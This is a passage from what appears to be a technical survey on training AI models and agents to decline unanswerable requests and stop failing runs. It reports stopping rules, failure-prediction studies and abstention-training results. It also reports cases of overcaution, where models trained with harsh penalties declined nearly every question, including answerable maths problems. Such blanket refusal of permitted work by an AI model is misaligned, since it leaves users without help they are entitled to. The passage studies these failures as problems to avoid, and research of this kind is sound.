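| Label | Merchant's request | What the coordinating model does |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Customers who might buy shoes wholesale | Asks what would count as a sign of interest |
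| Insufficient input | Buyers of French horns, trombones or trumpets | Asks which products the merchant means |
| Missing capability | Male customers aged 30 to 50 | Explains that it can't filter by sex or age, and offers other filters |
| Misrouting | Repeat visitors who have never bought anything | Has another model tag these visitors, then builds the group |

Before the change, the smaller model turned the request for wholesale buyers into a search for people who had viewed products tagged "wholesale". The search found nobody, so the coordinator told the merchant there were no such customers. Because the search had run without an error, the coordinator had no sign that the smaller model had guessed.

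Listing the four labels in the prompt raised the share of responses that passed the tests by only 2 percentage points, while training raised it by about 10. Nearly all of the gain came from the model that builds customer groups, which should have declined about 24% of its requests. The model that answers questions about sales figures should have declined under 2% of its requests, and its results barely changed.

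Xie and colleagues also ran the system alongside the existing one on 2,000 real requests. Experts judged that 84% of sessions succeeded, up from 71.5%. When a smaller model declined, it was right 93% of the time, but it attempted about 30% of the requests it should have declined.

### When to stop during a run

An agent should update its estimated chance of success as it works and compare it with the cost of the remaining work. Money already spent should not affect whether it continues. Suppose an agent is looking for a flight under a traveller's price limit and initially estimates an 80% chance that one exists. If one does, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Each search costs 8% of what the booking is worth, and the agent makes no mistakes once it finds a flight.

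Every empty search halves the odds that a suitable flight exists.

| Empty searches so far | Chance that a flight exists | Chance that the next search finds it | Expected gain from the next search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 11% | 6% | −0.02 |

The agent should stop after five empty searches, or immediately if it learns after the first that the route has closed.

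An irreversible step can make it worthwhile to continue. If the agent has already cancelled the traveller's old ticket, the traveller loses the trip when the agent stops. If that loss is as large as the value of a new booking, finding a flight is worth twice as much as it would be otherwise, and a sixth search is worthwhile. The traveller is still worse off than if the agent had searched before cancelling.

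### Do forecasts improve as agents work?

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models can make such updates. They recorded complete runs in four settings, including software repair and a warehouse simulation. They then showed the same model each run up to a given turn and asked how much more it would need to spend, or whether the task had become impossible.

Models recognised failure late. In runs that would fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Forecasts also didn't always improve during a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments of feasibility got better as it saw more of a box-pushing puzzle, but an open Qwen model's judgments got worse during software repair.

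Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, which isn't worthwhile if a success is worth much more than the tokens. The savings don't subtract the tokens used to ask the model for a forecast at every turn.

Another approach is to train a separate program to monitor the run. *StopLoss* (2026) predicts failure from short stretches of recent actions and tool results. Shi and colleagues cut the number of steps by 13% to 26% with a similar monitor, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026). But a monitor can look accurate just by detecting which tasks are hard, which an agent could have estimated before starting.

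Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, used 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents to test whether monitors could distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task. After 20,000 tokens, the monitors had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, even though 88% of the active runs in the main data set had tested some code and 33% had edited a file. On that data set, the AUROC reached only 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, when fewer than a quarter of the runs were still going. By contrast, the success rate of other attempts at the same task gave an AUROC of 0.97 across all tasks, because agents nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed at most tasks.

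These monitors used simple counts, text summaries or a very small language model, so a stronger model might find signs they missed. The study also concerns tasks that agents sometimes solve, whereas a single observation can be enough to justify stopping when a tool is missing or a route has closed.

Srinivasan and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if an agent had abandoned weak-looking runs and started again within the same total budget. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, restarting the lower-scoring half of the runs at 20,000 tokens would have reduced one agent's success rate from 46.2% to 41.5%. Continuing the runs gave more successes at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of settings they tried.

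Restarting an abandoned run works better when the new run keeps the old one's work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues report that one agent solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts, 66.8% when it restarted from nothing, and 71.8% when the new attempt received the edits from the old one. A travel-booking agent that gives up could likewise pass on the routes and prices it has checked, so the next agent or person doesn't have to repeat the search.

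## Can models be trained to decline at the right point?

Training can make a model decline many more of the questions it would get wrong, often while losing few right answers. The right point to decline is hard to teach because it differs between models. No model can answer a question about a Sunday flight that doesn't exist, so a training example can safely teach every model to decline it. But whether a model should decline a question about an obscure fare rule depends on whether it knows the rule, which training can change.

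### Teaching a model to say it is unsure

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is an early method that labels training questions by whether the model answers them correctly. The model answers each question once. The researchers then add "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it didn't, and train the model on the result. In a variant, they replace the answer to each failed question with an expression of uncertainty.

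Models trained to decline at the right point did so on 87% to 99% of questions with no valid answer, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary training. But this measure counts only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%.

The variant that replaces answers can make models decline far too often. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that this variant cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 45% to 29%. One reason is that similar questions can get opposite labels. If a model can correctly name one airline's main airport but not another's, it is trained to answer the first question and decline the second, although it represents the two almost identically.

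The labels also go out of date during training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on questions that it already answered correctly and confidently. Its chance of being right rose on 69% of the other questions where that chance had been below 50%. Some of these rises may have been small, but labels fixed before training would not reflect any of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore use "I don't know" as the label only for questions on which the model is usually wrong, uncertain and not improving.

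Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, saw a more extreme case. They trained a model to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that it had failed in all of 256 attempts. The model then declined 91% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems and solved only 2%, down from 83% before the training. But a model fine-tuned on the same factual questions with their real answers solved only 16%. The fine-tuning had evidently ruined the model's arithmetic, so the model trained to say "I don't know" may have been right to decline.

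### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning doesn't need fixed labels. The model attempts each training question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes those that beat the question's average score more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining earns d points. Answering then pays better than declining when the success probability p satisfies

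p > (c + d) / (1 + c)

If d is 0, this is the earlier threshold rule. Since p is the model's current success probability, the same reward can favour declining a question early in training and answering it later.

Wei and colleagues set c to 1 and trained a small Llama 3.1 model with several values of d. The model answered factual questions using search results. Before training, it got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong.

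| Reward for declining (d) | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When declining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, the model almost always guesses. Raising d, the reward for declining, from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 1.1 right ones. Raising it to 0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers but also 6.1 right ones, which is worthwhile only if wrong answers should be penalized more heavily than they were under this reward. At d = 1, declining would earn as much as a right answer, so a model that always declined would get the highest possible score.

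The penalty for wrong answers has a similar effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles with d = 0 and different values of c. With no penalty, the model never declined and got about 15% wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, it got less than 2% wrong and declined mostly hard puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything.

The best penalty for wrong answers depends on how serious an error is for the user. On competition mathematics, a model trained with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, while one trained with a penalty of 10 got about 63% right and 2.75% wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, the first model scores 81 per 100 questions and the second 60. If an error loses 10, they score 25 and 35. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to follow whatever penalty its prompt stated, but its rate of declining varied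 by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. The method from He and colleagues, described earlier, produced a much wider range.

### How training can end in declining everything

A harsh penalty can make a model start declining questions before it has learned the task. In the logic experiment, the model with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80 of training, but only 10% by step 300. The model with a penalty of 20 never recovered. If a model declines in every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same score, so training on that question doesn't make the model more likely to answer.

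Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model that initially got 70.1% of its answers to GSM8K problems right. At that rate, answering and declining earn the same on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. A model trained with a penalty of about 3 kept answering. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems.

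A penalty of 9 corresponds to a threshold of 0.90, so a model that judged each problem separately would have kept answering the ones it nearly always solved. Instead, training seems to have made the model more likely to decline in general.

Bottman and Oblomkov describe how a model may stop attempting answers before it has improved enough for attempts to be worthwhile. If it improves enough while it is still making some attempts, it starts making more of them again. They therefore suggest starting with generous rewards for attempts and making them less generous once the model has improved. They tested this on logic problems in which a model could either make an unproved claim for a guaranteed reward or attempt an answer that a program checked. When training began with the generous rewards, the model still chose the checkable answer on at least 67% of the relevant problems in all three runs.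 With the less generous rewards from the start, this share fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered only to between 20% and 47%.

### Adjusting for each question's difficulty

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's repeated attempts to measure how hard each question is. The model attempts each question eight times, and p̂ is the share of correct answers among the attempts that don't decline. Training adds 1 − 2p̂ to the weight of every attempt that declines. If the model declines four times and gets one of its four answers right, p̂ is 0.25 and declining gets a bonus of 0.5. If it gets three of the four right, declining gets a penalty of 0.5.

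Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward, but this also changed the average that right answers are compared with during training, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. Adjusting only the weight of the declining attempts avoids this problem.

With a penalty of 1, the ordinary three-outcome reward already favours declining when p̂ is below 0.5. TIAR's bonus strengthens that incentive without changing the threshold.

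The reported gains are correspondingly small. Pan and colleagues trained models on 656 factual questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions. They measured *F1*, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its declines that are correct. TIAR had a higher F1 than the ordinary three-outcome reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If a coin toss decided each dataset, TIAR would win at least that many about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was almost unchanged, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. The paper reports an average F1 of 71.9 for TIAR, but elsewhere it reports 72.45 for the ordinary reward. Each method was also trained only once, so there is little evidence that TIAR is better.

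### Rewarding a useful explanation

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for declining an unanswerable question and for identifying what prevents an answer. Declining earns 0.3 points, and the model earns another 0.7 if a second model judges that its explanation matches a reference. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and declining loses 1.

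Suppose a model would get half of the answerable questions right and could always explain what is missing from the unanswerable ones. Under these rewards, it should decline when its estimated probability that a question is unanswerable is above 60%. Without the penalty for declining answerable questions, the threshold would be 33%. The model never gains reward by declining a question just because it is too hard, since a wrong answer is not penalised.

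Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples written by a larger model, then applied these rewards.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
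| Fine-tuned only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Full training without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

The full method improved both declining and accuracy, but most of the improvement in declining came before reinforcement learning. Five examples in the prompt had a similar effect to fine-tuning, so the original model could already recognise many of the questions it should decline once it was shown how to respond to them. The penalty matters because without it, the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions (last row).

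### Training on one example

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained a model on a single problem. A payphone call lasts 36 minutes and the rate falls to 20 cents per minute after the sixteenth, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate, so it can't be answered. A frozen copy of the model is instructed to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The model being trained attempts the problem without this instruction, and for each token in its attempt, training moves its next-token probabilities towards the copy's. Ten updates, each based on 32 attempts, were enough to change its behaviour, and no one had to supply a correct answer or label the problem as unanswerable.

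The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, an open reasoning model, on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

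The missing rate was essential. When Li and Gu added it to the problem and repeated the training, the model declined no more often than before. Short problems without mathematics also worked if they left out necessary information. But some unanswerable problems had almost no effect, and the payphone problem worked better than all six that Li and Gu chose by a systematic ranking, so another single example would probably work less well.

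Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how many requests are unanswerable. More than half of the test questions were unanswerable. If only 10 of a company's 1,000 requests were, the trained model would correctly decline about one more of them than the original model with the instruction, but it would correctly answer about 32 fewer of the other 990.

### Do the gains carry over?

Training on one set of factual questions can help with others. Wei and colleagues' model, trained with d = 0, also did better on three sets it was not trained on. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its share of wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 14.9%, and its share of right answers rose from 44.6% to 52.3%. On GSM8K, errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% with no loss of accuracy.

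The gains can be much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question. Abstain-R1's rate of declining unanswerable questions rose by 59 percentage points on a test built from the same sources as its fine-tuning data, but by only 10 points on Abstain-QA, a separate benchmark. The payphone training did carry over to graduate-level science, where Qwen3-4B's rate nearly tripled to 72.5%.

All of these tests use single questions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear whether their results would hold for models that use tools. An agent may have to notice during a booking that the payment system has failed, and none of this training covers that.

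### Better judgment, or just more declining?

A model may withhold more wrong answers because it has become better at recognising them, or only because it declines more often. *Error at equal coverage* distinguishes the two by comparing models' error rates when they answer the same share of questions. In Wei and colleagues' results, for example, the model trained with d = −1 answered nearly every question and got 60% of its answers right. The one trained with d = 0 answered 76% and got 74% of its answers right.

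If the first model had declined 24% of the questions at random, it would still have answered about 60% of the rest correctly, so the second model was much better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. A fairer comparison would have the first model decline the 24% on which it was least confident. If that also raised its accuracy to 74%, the reward for declining would have changed only how often the model declined, and a confidence cutoff could have done the same without more training.

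Another test is how accurately the model ranks questions it should answer above those it should decline, as measured by AUROC. Moving only the cutoff leaves the AUROC unchanged, so an increase would show that the model had become better at separating the two groups. The average precision score used for R-Tuning is less suitable because it also rises when a model gets more answers right.

If a model can only answer or decline, how often it declines answerable and unanswerable questions gives some evidence of whether training has helped it tell them apart. Just making the model more willing to decline would raise both rates. Before training, Abstain-R1's model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Training raised the rate on unanswerable questions by 59 points but the rate on answerable ones by only 2, which a greater willingness to decline can't explain. On Abstain-QA,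 the rates rose by 10 and 1.5 points respectively, which also suggests the model got better at telling the questions apart, though by much less.

Li and Gu tested whether the payphone training changed the model's internal signals. They trained simple classifiers on the original model's activations to separate solvable problems from unanswerable ones, then applied the same classifiers to the trained model. The average AUROC was 0.957 before the payphone training and 0.955 after, so the model had not become noticeably better at detecting missing information.

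After training, the model was much more likely to act on the flaws it detected. When the original model's reasoning identified a flaw in an unanswerable question, it still gave an unsupported answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 4.5% after training. This change is valuable for questions with missing information, which the original model could already recognise, but less useful for questions that are merely too hard. Li and Gu found that with further training, the model increasingly declined difficult science questions that did have answers, because it can mistake a gap in its own knowledge for missing information in the question.
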